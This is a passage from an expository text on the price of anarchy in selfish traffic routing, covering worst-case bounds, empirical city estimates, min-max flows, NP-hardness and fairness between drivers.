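| 10 | 78.7% | 17.1 | 3.512 |
| 100 | 95.5% | 3.3 | 18.3 |

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that when travel-time functions are polynomials of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients, the worst-case ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the minimum possible grows like p/ln p, so it has no upper limit as p increases. With steep enough functions, an equilibrium can waste almost all of the time drivers spend, even with only two roads.

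For a fixed degree p, however, the table gives the worst case over all networks whose travel times are polynomials with no negative coefficients. The proof is the same as before, except that the correction on each link is at most β times x·t(x) instead of a quarter of it. Here β is the largest value of s(1 − sᵖ) for s between 0 and 1, which is 0.385 for degree 2, 0.472 for degree 3 and 0.535 for degree 4. The bound is then 1/(1 − β).

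The Bureau of Public Roads formula has degree 4, so total travel time at equilibrium is at most about 2.15 times the minimum. The ratio gets close to that only when flows are far above capacity. On a road at capacity, congestion accounts for only 0.15/1.15, or 13%, of the travel time, and the fixed part contributes nothing to the correction. If no road carries more than its capacity at equilibrium, β is at most 0.07, and total travel time is at most 7.5% above the minimum. If some roads carry twice their capacity, the limit rises to 61%.

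With Wardrop's own function, b/(1 − q/p), the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the minimum has no upper limit, because travel time grows without limit as the added flow q approaches p. The function has the same shape as the delay in a standard queueing model, for which Roughgarden also computed the exact bound. If no road carries more than 90% of its limiting flow, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 2.08 times the minimum. At 99%, it is at most 5.5 times the minimum.

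Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for any continuous travel-time functions that never fall as flow rises, total travel time at equilibrium is no more than the minimum total for twice as many drivers between every origin and destination. This follows quickly from the argument above. Let y now be a flow that carries the doubled traffic. At the frozen equilibrium travel times, those drivers would need at least 2C(x) in total, because none of them could take less time than the fastest route. The correction on each link is at most x·t(x), so the corrections add up to at most C(x), and C(y) ≥ 2C(x) − C(x) = C(x).

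On Pigou's road with a power of 100, the optimum for one unit of traffic takes about a twentieth of the equilibrium's total time. With two units, more than half of the drivers have to take the long road, and the optimum's total is higher than the equilibrium's total for one unit. But the guarantee is modest, because a city whose equilibrium is no worse than optimal routing for twice its traffic could still lose a great deal of time.

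### Why a larger network is no worse

The worst-case waste is the same in a large network with thousands of origins and destinations as on two parallel roads, even though drivers on different trips in the large network can get in each other's way at every junction.

The proof shows why. It uses the network only once, in the frozen-times inequality, which holds for any shape of network and any number of origin–destination pairs. The rest of the proof treats each link separately. If the correction is at most a quarter of x·t(x) on each link, the total correction is at most a quarter of total travel time, however many links there are. Two parallel roads are enough to reach the bound if one is the link with the worst correction and the other always takes as long as that link does when everyone uses it.

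This construction needs a road with a constant travel time. If the allowed travel-time functions do not include constants, many parallel roads with that same travel time when empty can replace it, because traffic spread thinly over them hardly slows any of them. If every road has zero travel time when empty, the bound still holds but may overstate the worst-case loss. For example, if all the travel-time functions are monomials of the same degree, the equilibrium is already optimal.

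The result is specific to this benchmark and this model. Roughgarden points out that the worst case gets worse as networks grow if the benchmark is the longest journey instead of total travel time, and that the result also fails when individual users control a noticeable share of the traffic. It also covers only the worst case, so two networks with the same kinds of road can have quite different ratios, and the theorem doesn't show how close a given city comes to 4/3 or 2.15.

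### Estimates for cities

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, an early attempt to estimate this loss, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) used Google Maps to build networks of the principal roads of Boston, London and New York. The Boston network has 88 junctions and 246 links. For 10,000 vehicles an hour travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common, they computed a price of anarchy of 1.30. The maximum was 1.24 for trips between Borough and Farringdon underground stations in London, and 1.28 for trips from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel in New York.

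The time wasted in Boston equals 30% of the minimum travel time, which is 23% of the time drivers actually spend. The paper describes this as drivers wasting 30% of their travel time, which overstates the share.

There are several reasons to treat these numbers as high. In each calculation, all traffic travels between one origin and one destination on otherwise empty roads, and the figures are the peaks over all the traffic volumes tried. Youn and colleagues also used a version of the Bureau of Public Roads formula, taken from a fit to traffic data, with a coefficient of 0.2 and delay that rises with the tenth power of flow. With that function, the link-by-link bound allows a loss of at most 13.5% if no road exceeds its capacity, so a loss of 30% is possible only because the model puts more vehicles on some roads than they can carry.

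Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, started from measurements instead. They had average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts. Their method had four steps:

1. Convert speeds into flows, using a simple model of how speed depends on traffic.
2. Estimate how many drivers travel between each origin and destination, and a travel-time function under which the observed flows are as close as possible to an equilibrium.
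3. Adjust the demand so that the model's equilibrium reproduces the observed flows better.
4. Compute the system optimum for the estimated demand, and divide the total travel time of the observed flows by the total at that optimum.

During the afternoon peak in April 2012, the ratio of total travel time to its system-optimum value averaged about 1.5 on each of three networks, with 24, 74 and 258 links. Daily ratios on the 74-link network ranged from close to 1 to above 2.2.

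Using real data is an improvement, but the fourth step creates a problem because the numerator comes from observed flows, which need not be an equilibrium of the fitted model. Any error in the flows or the demand can make the observed flows look inefficient, and the ratio then includes this apparent inefficiency in the time lost to selfish driving. One of the paper's results suggests that this happened. On a Sunday afternoon the largest network had almost no congestion, yet system-optimal routing still appeared to reduce travel time, and more consistently across the region than on a weekday. With so little congestion, drivers at equilibrium are already on nearly the shortest routes, so rerouting them should save almost no time. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results are only estimates, and name the conversion from speed to flow and the estimation of demand as sources of error.

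Computing both totals from the same model avoids the problem and gives much smaller losses. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (2025) did this for five networks from a public collection that researchers use to test traffic models. Losses ranged from 1% in Anaheim to 4% in Sioux Falls, with Barcelona, part of Berlin and eastern Massachusetts in between. The loss for eastern Massachusetts is therefore no more than 4% in this study, compared with about 50% in another. Differences in demand might explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

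Estimates of the loss vary even for one test network. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, found a loss of only 0.5% in Sioux Falls at a median flow of about 360,000 trips an hour. They used Bureau of Public Roads functions and 528 origin–destination pairs, but allowed each pair only the five routes that are shortest when the roads are empty. This restriction gives the planner fewer alternatives, which may account for part of the difference from 4%.

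Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also report a study that used data from thousands of commuting students in Singapore to estimate an upper limit on the price of anarchy. The limit was between 1.11 and 1.22, so the actual ratio should be lower.

A loss of a few percent seems most credible for a whole city, though losses of 20 or 30% are plausible for a single heavily used trip at its worst moment. But the low estimates come from static models. A planner who could also change when people set off, or stop queues from blocking junctions, might save more time than these models estimate.

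### Light and heavy traffic

Several of these studies found that, as traffic increases, the ratio rises from 1 and then falls back towards 1, often with several peaks along the way. Youn and colleagues explain this by comparing the sums that the two flows minimise. With affine travel times, equilibrium minimises the sum of ax + bx²/2 over the links, while the system optimum minimises the sum of ax + bx². In light traffic the squared terms are negligible, so the two sums are almost the same. In heavy traffic the squared terms dominate, so one sum is almost exactly twice the other, and the same flow minimises both. The two flows can differ substantially only at intermediate traffic levels, where fixed travel time and congestion delay are of similar size.

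Pigou's roads show the whole pattern. Let M be the amount of traffic.

- Up to M = 1/2, everyone takes the short road in both flows, and the ratio is 1.
- Between 1/2 and 1, the planner keeps the short road at 1/2 while drivers go on filling it. The ratio is M²/(M − 1/4), which climbs from 1 to 4/3.
- Above 1, extra drivers take the long road in both flows. The ratio is M/(M − 1/4), which is 1.14 at M = 2 and 1.03 at M = 10.

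In the last range the ratio falls only because total travel time grows. The time lost stays at a quarter of an hour multiplied by one unit of traffic, however many more drivers arrive. The ratio is therefore misleading for a planner who wants to know whether a toll would pay for itself, since that depends on the hours lost.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that the ratio approaches 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy on every network with polynomial travel times, provided each origin–destination pair keeps a fixed share of total traffic. If each pair has a single fastest route on empty roads, the ratio is exactly 1 below some level of traffic. In their Sioux Falls calculations, that level was about 37,000 trips an hour, roughly a tenth of the median flow.

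How quickly the loss fades in heavy traffic depends on whether travel time rises with the same power of flow on every road. On two parallel roads with travel times of x and x², the ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time exceeds 1 by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√M, where M is total traffic, so quadrupling the traffic only halves the excess. If every road follows the Bureau of Public Roads formula with a power of 4, the excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/M⁴.

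One exception in the paper is a network of three parallel roads, two of which have travel times that oscillate slightly around a power of x, in waves that get longer as flow increases. The functions are smooth and convex, yet the price of anarchy stays above a fixed value greater than 1 at every level of traffic. Real roads are unlikely to behave like this. A more realistic exception arises when traffic grows unevenly. If one unit of traffic uses Pigou's roads and all the growth is on a separate road whose travel time is always zero, the price of anarchy stays at 4/3 however large the total becomes.

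Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues conclude that in very heavy traffic selfish routing is not the real cause of delay, and that sophisticated tolls would gain little. This is right in the limit, but the limit involves flows many times greater than real roads can carry. The intermediate range matters more for an ordinary rush hour, and the theorem gives little guidance there.

### When demand changes for some trips and not others

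Traffic rarely grows by the same percentage everywhere, so Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, study the ratio with each origin–destination pair's demand as a separate variable. They analyse an example with three places, A, B and C. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take x minutes when x drivers use them, and a direct road from A to C takes 90 + x minutes. Only drivers going from A to C have a choice of route.

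Suppose 30 drivers go from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C. At equilibrium, all 15 travel through B. The roads from A to B and from B to C then carry 45 drivers each and take 45 minutes each, so the trip from A to C takes 90 minutes, the same as the empty direct road. A planner would send all 15 by the direct road. They would each take 105 minutes, 15 more than before, but the 60 local drivers would each save 15 minutes. Total travel time would fall from 4,050 minutes to 3,375, a ratio of 6/5, the highest this network can produce.

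That peak occurs exactly where the routes in use are about to change. With slightly more traffic, some drivers would start using the direct road at equilibrium. The planner would have no reason to send anyone through B if there were slightly more local traffic relative to through traffic. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for affine travel times, the ratio within any region of demand where the same routes stay in use at equilibrium is highest on the region's boundary.

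The ratio can also have a kink where the set of used routes changes, and a real network has many such points. In an affine version of Sioux Falls, with all demands rising in proportion, Wang and colleagues found 247 points at which the system optimum's routes change. Each has a counterpart at twice the demand, where the equilibrium's routes change. This happens because an affine link's marginal cost at any flow equals its travel time at double that flow, which is also the basis of Cole and colleagues' result on tolls. The thresholds of 1/2 and 1 on Pigou's roads fit the same pattern.

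When demand for one trip grows, drivers making other trips may be the ones who change route. When Wang and colleagues increased only the traffic from junction 10 to junction 16 in Sioux Falls, those drivers stayed on the direct link throughout. Two nearby kinks came from other drivers. One group stopped using a route that shared the link, and another started using a route that avoided it. A city's price of anarchy therefore describes only one pattern of demand, and a new housing estate or a closed factory could raise or lower it.

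### Drivers who only roughly minimise their time

Few drivers know travel times to the minute, and many accept a slightly slower route out of habit or because a navigation app suggests it. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) study how this affects total travel time. They allow any flow in which each driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest available, so ε = 0.01 means a tolerance of 1%.

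A small tolerance for slower routes can have a much larger effect on travel time. In a network made of ten copies of Pigou's two roads, placed end to end, everyone takes the short road each time at equilibrium, and the trip takes ten hours. If each driver instead takes the long road exactly once, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each stage, every short road carries nine-tenths of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours. Every trip then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours, while a driver who took only short roads would need 9.0 hours. Each driver's route is therefore about 1% slower than the best available, but the trip takes 9% less time than at the exact equilibrium.

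For travel times that are polynomials of degree d, Cheng and Jiang prove that the largest possible change in total travel time, up or down, is about √(dε) when ε is small. With a tolerance of 1% and the usual fourth power, that is around 20%. The changes are smaller on series-parallel networks, which consist only of roads joined end to end or side by side. If no route in such a network has more than h links, total travel time can fall by at most about hε and rise by at most ε. The larger changes are possible only if a link crosses from one route to another, and most street networks have such links.

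These are worst cases, and an ordinary city may be far less sensitive. Still, a navigation service that persuaded drivers to accept routes 1% slower than the fastest might recover a good part of the loss without charging anyone. If it assigned those routes carelessly, it could add to the loss. Small estimates of the price of anarchy are also hard to verify on real roads, because drivers who don't take exactly the fastest route could, in principle, change total travel time by more than a computed loss of 1 to 4%.

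## Judging the equilibrium by the longest journey

Total travel time can fall while some journeys get longer, as happens on Wardrop's two routes. Someone who plans an evacuation, or who has promised that nobody will travel for more than an hour, cares more about the longest journey than the total. The benchmark is then a min-max flow, which makes the longest journey as short as possible, and the price of anarchy is the longest journey at user equilibrium divided by the longest journey in that flow.

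The worst-case loss measured by the longest journey, unlike the worst-case loss in total travel time, depends on the shape of the network and the number of origin–destination pairs.

### Parallel routes

If all drivers travel from one origin to one destination by routes that share no links, a user equilibrium is always a min-max flow, however steep the travel-time functions are. To see why, let T be the travel time at equilibrium, and suppose that in some other flow every driver arrived in less than T.

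1. Take any route in use at equilibrium. It takes T with its equilibrium flow, and its travel time never falls as flow rises. If drivers on it now arrive in less than T, it must carry fewer of them than before.
2. At equilibrium these routes carried all the drivers. Each of them now carries fewer, so some drivers are left over.
3. The leftover drivers must be on routes that were empty at equilibrium. Such a route takes at least T even when empty, since otherwise drivers would have switched to it. The leftover drivers therefore need T or more, which contradicts the assumption.

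By this benchmark, the equilibria on Wardrop's two routes and Pigou's two roads are both perfectly efficient. So is the equilibrium on Pigou's roads with a power of 100, even though total travel time is far above its minimum.

Minimizing the longest journey can be a weak test of efficiency. On Pigou's roads, the long road always takes an hour, and the short road takes an hour when every driver uses it. The longest journey is therefore an hour however the drivers divide, so every possible flow is a min-max flow. On Wardrop's routes, where travel times rise strictly with flow, the equilibrium is the only min-max flow.

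*Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2007) credits the parallel-route result to Artur Czumaj and co-authors. The result extends slightly beyond parallel routes. *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) proves that no reassignment of drivers can shorten everybody's journey in a network where every route has at least one link that belongs to no other route. One such network is a road out of town that forks into two, with a separate bypass around the road and both branches. Since all drivers take the same time T at equilibrium, a flow whose longest journey was below T would shorten everybody's journey, so no such flow exists.

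### A few large users instead of many small ones

The first study of the price of anarchy used roughly this benchmark, on parallel links, but got a different answer. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999), motivated by Internet traffic, models a finite number of users who each send a fixed load over one of several links. On identical links, the delay on each link equals its total load. Because each route is a single link, the expected load on the busiest link, which is the paper's benchmark, is also the expected longest delay.

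Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou called their measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou coined "price of anarchy" two years later, and the abstract of their journal version (2009) uses the newer name.

Their simplest example has two users, each with a load of 1, and two identical links. Suppose each user picks a link by tossing a coin. This is an equilibrium because the other user is equally likely to be on either link, so neither user can gain by favouring one. The largest load is 1 if they pick different links and 2 if they pick the same one. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected maximum load is 3/2. A planner would put the users on different links, for a maximum load of 1.

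Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the worst ratio for two identical links, whatever the number of users. With three users on three links, random choice gives an expected maximum of 17/9, or about 1.89, and with m users on m links the ratio grows in proportion to log m/log log m. If the links have different speeds, the worst-case ratio grows slightly faster, in proportion to log m/log log log m (Czumaj and Vöcking, 2002, *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*).

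Part of this loss comes from chance. The two users could also settle on separate links, which is an equilibrium with no loss, but the ratio is based on the worst equilibrium. The rest comes from the size of the users. Suppose two users with loads of 2 share one link and two users with loads of 1 share the other. The links then have loads of 4 and 2. A large user who moved would raise the second link's load to 4 and gain nothing, so nobody moves. Yet putting one large and one small user on each link would reduce the maximum load to 3. In the fluid model, a driver who switches adds nothing noticeable to the new route, so drivers keep switching until the delays are equal.

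The fluid result is probably the better guide for commuters, since thousands of them use the same road, but it is not entirely reliable. In *Selfish traffic allocation for server farms*, Krysta, Czumaj and Voecking (2003) studied web servers and allowed delay to rise with load in more general ways, as it does in a queue. They found that even a negligible amount of indivisibility can cause a dramatic loss. Small random differences from day to day might have a similar effect on a road close to capacity, where a few extra vehicles cause a long delay.

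### Routes with links in common

In the fluid model, the parallel-route result can fail when one set of parallel roads follows another. Milchtaich's example is a seaside town with two beaches, where visitors spend a weekend and go to one beach each day, either the same one twice or each of them once. If a fraction x of the visitors choose a beach on a given day, each of them has a disutility from travel and crowding of 2x at the North Beach and 2 + x at the South Beach, which is further away but longer.

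At equilibrium, everyone goes to the North Beach on both days, at a cost of 2 a day and 4 for the weekend. The South Beach would also cost 2 a day for the first person to go there. If instead half the visitors went north on Saturday and south on Sunday, and the other half did the reverse, each visitor's cost would be 1 on one day and 2.5 on the other, or 3.5 in total, so everybody would be better off.

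On each separate day, the equilibrium minimises the maximum cost, as the theorem requires. Nobody's cost exceeds 2, whereas taking turns exposes half the visitors to a cost of 2.5. But the benchmark is the cost of the whole weekend, and when visitors take turns, nobody has a cost of 2.5 on both days. The same happens on roads if two copies of Pigou's network are placed end to end. At equilibrium, everyone takes two hours. If each driver takes the short road once and the long road once, with half the drivers in each order, everyone takes an hour and a half.

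The ratio of those times is 4/3, and for affine travel times and one origin–destination pair it cannot be higher. This follows from the bound on total travel time. Let ρ be any such bound for the network in question. Then

T = average at equilibrium
≤ ρ × average at the system optimum
≤ ρ × average in a min-max flow
≤ ρ × longest journey in a min-max flow

The first line holds because all drivers take the same time at equilibrium, so the average and the maximum are equal. The second line is the bound on total travel time. The third holds because the system optimum has the lowest average of any flow, and the last holds because a flow's average never exceeds its maximum. Correa and colleagues attribute the observation to Dror Weitz, who made it in 2001.

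When there is one origin and one destination, all the bounds on total travel time therefore also apply to the longest journey. With the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the longest journey at equilibrium takes at most 2.15 times as long as necessary, and at most 7.5% longer than necessary if no road carries more than its capacity.

These bounds are about as tight as they were for total time. If three copies of Pigou's roads are joined end to end, with x⁴ hours on each short road, everyone takes three hours at equilibrium. If instead each driver takes the long road exactly once, with a third of them doing so at each stage, each short road carries two-thirds of the traffic and takes 16/81 of an hour. The whole trip then takes 1 + 32/81 hours, or about 84 minutes, so the equilibrium trip is 2.15 times as long.

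The same inequalities show that, with one origin–destination pair, an equilibrium that is also a system optimum is a min-max flow. The converse is false, as Wardrop's two routes show.

### Steep travel times and the number of junctions

With arbitrarily steep travel-time functions, ρ has no upper limit, so the argument above gives no bound. But for networks with one origin–destination pair, Lin, Roughgarden and colleagues (2011) proved in *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing* that the worst possible ratio for the longest journey is exactly n − 1, where n is the number of junctions, including the origin and destination.

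Their worst case is again a chain of two-road stages. With n = 4, the chain has four junctions with three stages between them. At each stage, the slow road always takes an hour. The fast road takes no time until it carries two-thirds of the drivers, and beyond that its travel time rises, reaching an hour when everyone uses it.

At equilibrium, everyone takes the fast road at every stage and travels for three hours. Nobody gains by switching, because both roads take an hour at each stage. The drivers could instead split into three equal groups, with each group taking the slow road at a different stage.

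| Group | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Slow, 1 hour | Fast, 0 | Fast, 0 | 1 hour |
| Second third | Fast, 0 | Slow, 1 hour | Fast, 0 | 1 hour |
| Last third | Fast, 0 | Fast, 0 | Slow, 1 hour | 1 hour |

Each fast road carries exactly two-thirds of the drivers and takes no time, so the longest journey falls from three hours to one. With n junctions there are n − 1 stages, and the fast roads take no time until they carry more than a fraction (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the traffic. The longest journey takes n − 1 hours at equilibrium and one hour when drivers take turns.

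The proof that nothing worse can happen is close to the one for parallel routes:

1. List the junctions in order of how long it takes to reach them from the origin at equilibrium. The destination is T away, and there are at most n − 1 steps in the list before it. At least one of those steps is therefore T/(n − 1) or longer.
2. Draw a line across the network at that step, with the earlier junctions on one side and the later ones on the other. At equilibrium, every driver crosses the line once and nobody comes back. (This needs some care over ties in the list and over traffic that goes round in circles, but neither causes real trouble.)
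3. In any other flow, all the drivers still have to cross. They cannot all do so on links that carry less traffic than before, so some link across the line carries at least as much.
4. That link takes at least as long as it did at equilibrium, and at equilibrium it took at least T/(n − 1), since otherwise drivers could have reached its far end sooner. Somebody in the new flow therefore spends at least T/(n − 1) on that link alone.

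When the origin and destination are the only two junctions, all routes are parallel and the bound is 1, so the parallel-route theorem is a special case.

For a real city the bound of n − 1 is useless, because n is in the thousands. The bound that depends on the travel-time functions is much lower, and real roads take some time to travel even when they are less than two-thirds full. The n − 1 bound is more useful for explaining where the loss comes from. Drivers can make the longest journey worse only by failing to take turns, and they can fail again at each additional stage.

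### Several origins

With several origin–destination pairs, the first step of the argument for ρ fails because journeys for different pairs take different times at equilibrium, and the longest can be far above the average. Correa and colleagues give a weaker bound, showing that a pair with a fraction s of all drivers has an equilibrium travel time at most ρ/s times the longest journey in a min-max flow. For a pair with 1% of the drivers and affine travel times, the bound is about 133 times that journey.

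Something like that can happen even if all drivers have the same destination. In an example from Correa and colleagues, adapted here with round numbers, three villages lie along the way to a city. Village 1 is the nearest and has 1,000 drivers, Village 2 has 100 and Village 3 has 10. Two roads, one wide and one narrow, lead from each village to the next place on the way. The wide road always takes an hour. With x vehicles on it, the narrow road takes x/1,000 hours from Village 1, x/100 from Village 2 and x/10 from Village 3, so it takes an hour when it carries as many vehicles as the village has drivers.

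At equilibrium, the narrow road at each village fills until it takes an hour. This happens, for example, if the local drivers take it and everyone passing through takes the wide road. Every stage then takes an hour on either road, and drivers from Village 3 travel for three hours.

Now suppose every driver takes the wide road out of their own village and narrow roads after that. The narrow road out of Village 2 carries only the 10 drivers from Village 3 and takes 0.1 hours. The narrow road out of Village 1 carries 110 drivers and takes 0.11 hours.

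| Origin | Drivers | Hours at equilibrium | Hours in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Village 2 | 100 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Village 3 | 10 | 3 | 1.21 |

The longest journey time falls by 60%, and no driver's journey takes longer than before. The flow is not an equilibrium, because any driver from Village 1 could take the narrow road and arrive in under seven minutes.

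Total travel time falls by only 9%, from 1,230 hours to 1,123. The lowest possible total is 952.5 hours, so the price of anarchy for total time is 1,230/952.5, or 1.29, which is within the usual limit of 4/3. The drivers with the longest journeys are too few to affect the total much.

If each village had a hundredth of the previous one's drivers instead of a tenth, the alternative's longest journey would be 1.02 hours. The equilibrium's longest journey grows in proportion to the number of villages. With ten villages, the furthest drivers would travel for ten hours when little more than one was possible. The loss grows without limit as the network grows, even though every travel time is affine. Lin and colleagues report that Weitz had already found an example with many separate origin–destination pairs where the ratio is roughly half the number of junctions.

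Hard limits on capacity can cause the same loss with a single origin. Correa and colleagues add a common starting point to the example and connect it to each village by a link that takes no time but can carry exactly that village's drivers. All these links have to be full for everyone to get through, so the drivers are spread over the villages just as before. (Unlike the capacity in the Bureau of Public Roads formula, these limits are absolute.)

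Some network shapes keep the loss small. *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (Winzen, 2012) studies a ring on which a finite number of users each choose to travel clockwise or anticlockwise. With affine travel times, the longest journey at equilibrium is at most twice the minimum possible, even though users have different origins and destinations.

### Exponential losses with two pairs

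When travel-time functions are steep, adding a second origin–destination pair worsens the equilibrium far more than adding junctions does. Lin and colleagues construct networks in which two equal groups of drivers travel between different points by routes that meet repeatedly. At equilibrium, members of each group take short cuts over links that the other group also needs. The extra traffic is just enough to overload those links, and their delays follow the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), each the sum of the two before it.

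One network in the series has 36 junctions, and its longest journey at equilibrium takes 610 hours. If both groups stayed off the short cuts, one group would travel for an hour and the other for zero hours, so the longest journey at equilibrium is 610 times as long as it would be then. With one origin–destination pair, the ratio could not exceed 35 in a network of that size. Across the series, the ratio grows exponentially with the size of the network.

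Lin and colleagues also prove that the ratio cannot grow much faster than that. For a network with k pairs, n junctions and m links, it is at most 2 raised to a power proportional to the smaller of kn and m log n, whatever the travel-time functions. For a fixed number of pairs, the upper and lower bounds nearly match.

The 610-hour figure is hard to take seriously as a warning about roads, because the proof relies on a link's travel time jumping from zero to its full value when the flow rises by less than one part in 260,000. The line of villages is more worrying because it needs only affine travel times and a population that thins out with distance from the city.

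However, drivers can waste time even when the ratio is 1. If one remote farm is three hours from the city on empty roads, no planner can bring the longest journey below three hours. Everyone else could waste an hour a day without changing the ratio, as long as none of their journeys took longer than three hours.

### Why a min-max flow is hard to compute

A planner who wanted to do better than the equilibrium would first have to find a min-max flow, which is much harder than finding either of Wardrop's flows.

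Beckmann's function and total travel time both depend only on link flows and are convex under the usual assumptions, so a method that keeps reducing either one will find the corresponding solution, the equilibrium or the system optimum. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (Morandi, 2021) describes the classic method, named after Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe. It assigns all drivers to the currently fastest routes, moves the flow part of the way towards that assignment, recalculates the travel times and repeats.

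The maximum travel time counts only routes in use, so it can drop abruptly when the last driver leaves a slow route. Correa and colleagues prove that finding a min-max flow is NP-hard, even with affine travel times and a single origin–destination pair. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

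The proof uses a problem called Partition, which is known to be NP-hard. The task is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. This is possible for 1, 2 and 3, since 1 + 2 = 3, but not for 1, 2 and 4. With a long list of large numbers, the answer can be very hard to find.

We can turn such a list into a road network by chaining together one stage for each number q. At each stage, drivers choose between a road that always takes q hours and one that takes qx hours when a fraction x of them use it. Each stage is a copy of Pigou's roads with the travel times multiplied by q. If S is the sum of the list, the lowest possible average journey time is therefore 3S/4, and drivers achieve it only if they split evenly between the two roads at every stage.

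The longest journey cannot be shorter than the average, so it is at least 3S/4. It equals 3S/4 only if drivers split evenly between the two roads at every stage and every driver takes exactly 3S/4 hours. With half the drivers on each variable road, a driver who takes the variable road at stages whose numbers add up to A, and the fixed road at the others, takes A/2 + (S − A) hours. This equals 3S/4 only if A = S/2, so the numbers at those stages make up exactly half of the total, which solves the Partition problem.

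Conversely, any solution to the Partition problem gives a flow whose longest trip takes 3S/4 hours. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, half the drivers take the variable road at the third stage and fixed roads at the first two, for a trip of 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5 hours. The others do the reverse and take 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 hours. With 1, 2 and 4, the target is 5.25 hours, and no flow reaches it. Anyone who could always compute how short the longest trip can be made could therefore solve Partition.

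In the last example, with the numbers 1, 2 and 4, suppose 4/7 of the drivers take the variable road at the third stage only, and the rest take the variable roads at the first two. Everyone's trip then takes 5.29 hours, which is within 1% of the unreachable target. The proof rules out an efficient method for finding the exact minimum in every case, but it does not rule out one for getting close to the minimum when travel times are affine. With arbitrary nonlinear travel-time functions, even getting within some fixed percentage of the minimum is NP-hard, as Correa and colleagues note from earlier work on evacuation-type flows.

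When all drivers share an origin and a destination, computing the user equilibrium is an easy way to come moderately close to minimizing the longest journey, as Stier-Moses (2004) points out in *Selfish versus Coordinated Routing in Network Games*. With affine travel times, the longest journey at equilibrium is at most a third longer than the minimum.

### Link flows do not determine the longest journey

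The number of vehicles on each link determines total travel time but generally not the longest journey, which also depends on which links each driver uses.

In the chain for 1, 2 and 3, the arrangement above puts half the drivers on every road and gives everyone a journey of 4.5 hours. The link flows are the same if half the drivers always take the variable road and the other half always take the fixed road, but the first group then travels for 3 hours and the second for 6. Detectors that count vehicles on each road would record the same numbers in both cases, and total travel time is also the same. Yet the first arrangement is a min-max flow, while the longest journey in the second is a third longer.

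The same link flows can often be split into routes in more than one way. At a user equilibrium the split does not affect the longest journey, since every route in use between the same two points takes equally long. For a min-max flow, which makes the longest journey as short as possible, the split can matter. Correa and colleagues prove that finding the right routes is NP-hard even when the correct flow on every link is known. A planner would therefore have to specify the routes, but would need no more of them for each origin–destination pair than the network has links, because any flow can be replaced by one that stays within that limit and whose longest journey is no longer.

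## Fairness between drivers and the case for each benchmark

Unfairness is the usual measure of how much travel times differ between drivers making the same trip, which isn't measured by either the total travel time or the longest journey. For a given origin and destination, it is the longest travel time divided by the shortest, counting only routes in use. It is 1 at every user equilibrium, because drivers making the same trip then take equally long. If a network has several origin–destination pairs, its unfairness is that of the most unequal pair.

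### Three flows, three winners

Correa and colleagues built a small network in which one flow minimizes the maximum travel time, another minimizes the average travel time, and a third minimizes unfairness. Everyone drives through two stages. At each stage, a fraction x of the drivers take a fast road, which takes x² hours, and the remaining fraction y take a slow road, which takes 1 + 1.5y² hours.

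At equilibrium, everyone takes both fast roads and travels for two hours. The slow road would take an hour even when empty, so nobody gains by switching.

In the min-max flow, no driver takes the slow road twice. If a fraction y of drivers take it only at the first stage and an equal fraction take it only at the second, each of these drivers travels for (1 − y)² + 1 + 1.5y² hours, which is smallest when y = 2/5. So 80% of drivers travel for 1.6 hours, while the other 20% use the fast road at both stages and travel for 0.72 hours.

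At the system optimum, the two roads at each stage have the same marginal cost, so 3x² = 1 + 4.5y². That puts 69% of drivers on the fast road, which takes 0.48 hours, and 31% on the slow one, which takes 1.14 hours. The condition determines how many drivers use each road, but not which drivers. The longest journey is 1.62 hours if nobody takes the slow road twice, but 2.29 hours if the same 31% take it at both stages.

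| | Longest journey (hours) | Average journey (hours) | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max flow | 1.600 | 1.424 | 2.22 |
| System optimum, nobody on the slow road twice | 1.620 | 1.366 | 1.70 |
| System optimum, same drivers on the slow road twice | 2.287 | 1.366 | 2.40 |
| User equilibrium | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.00 |

The longest journey in the min-max flow is barely a minute shorter than in the better version of the optimum, while the average journey is three and a half minutes longer and travel times are less equal. Travel times are perfectly equal in the equilibrium, but every driver would arrive sooner in the min-max flow.

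### Guarantees for affine travel times

With one origin–destination pair and affine travel times, none of these three kinds of flow can perform very badly on any of the measures. Correa and colleagues tabulated the worst cases. The first two columns of their table compare each flow with the lowest value any flow achieves.

| | Longest journey | Average journey | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max flow | 1 | 4/3 | 1* |
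| System optimum | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| User equilibrium | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1 |

The entries for the equilibrium are the bounds from the last two sections, together with its equal travel times.

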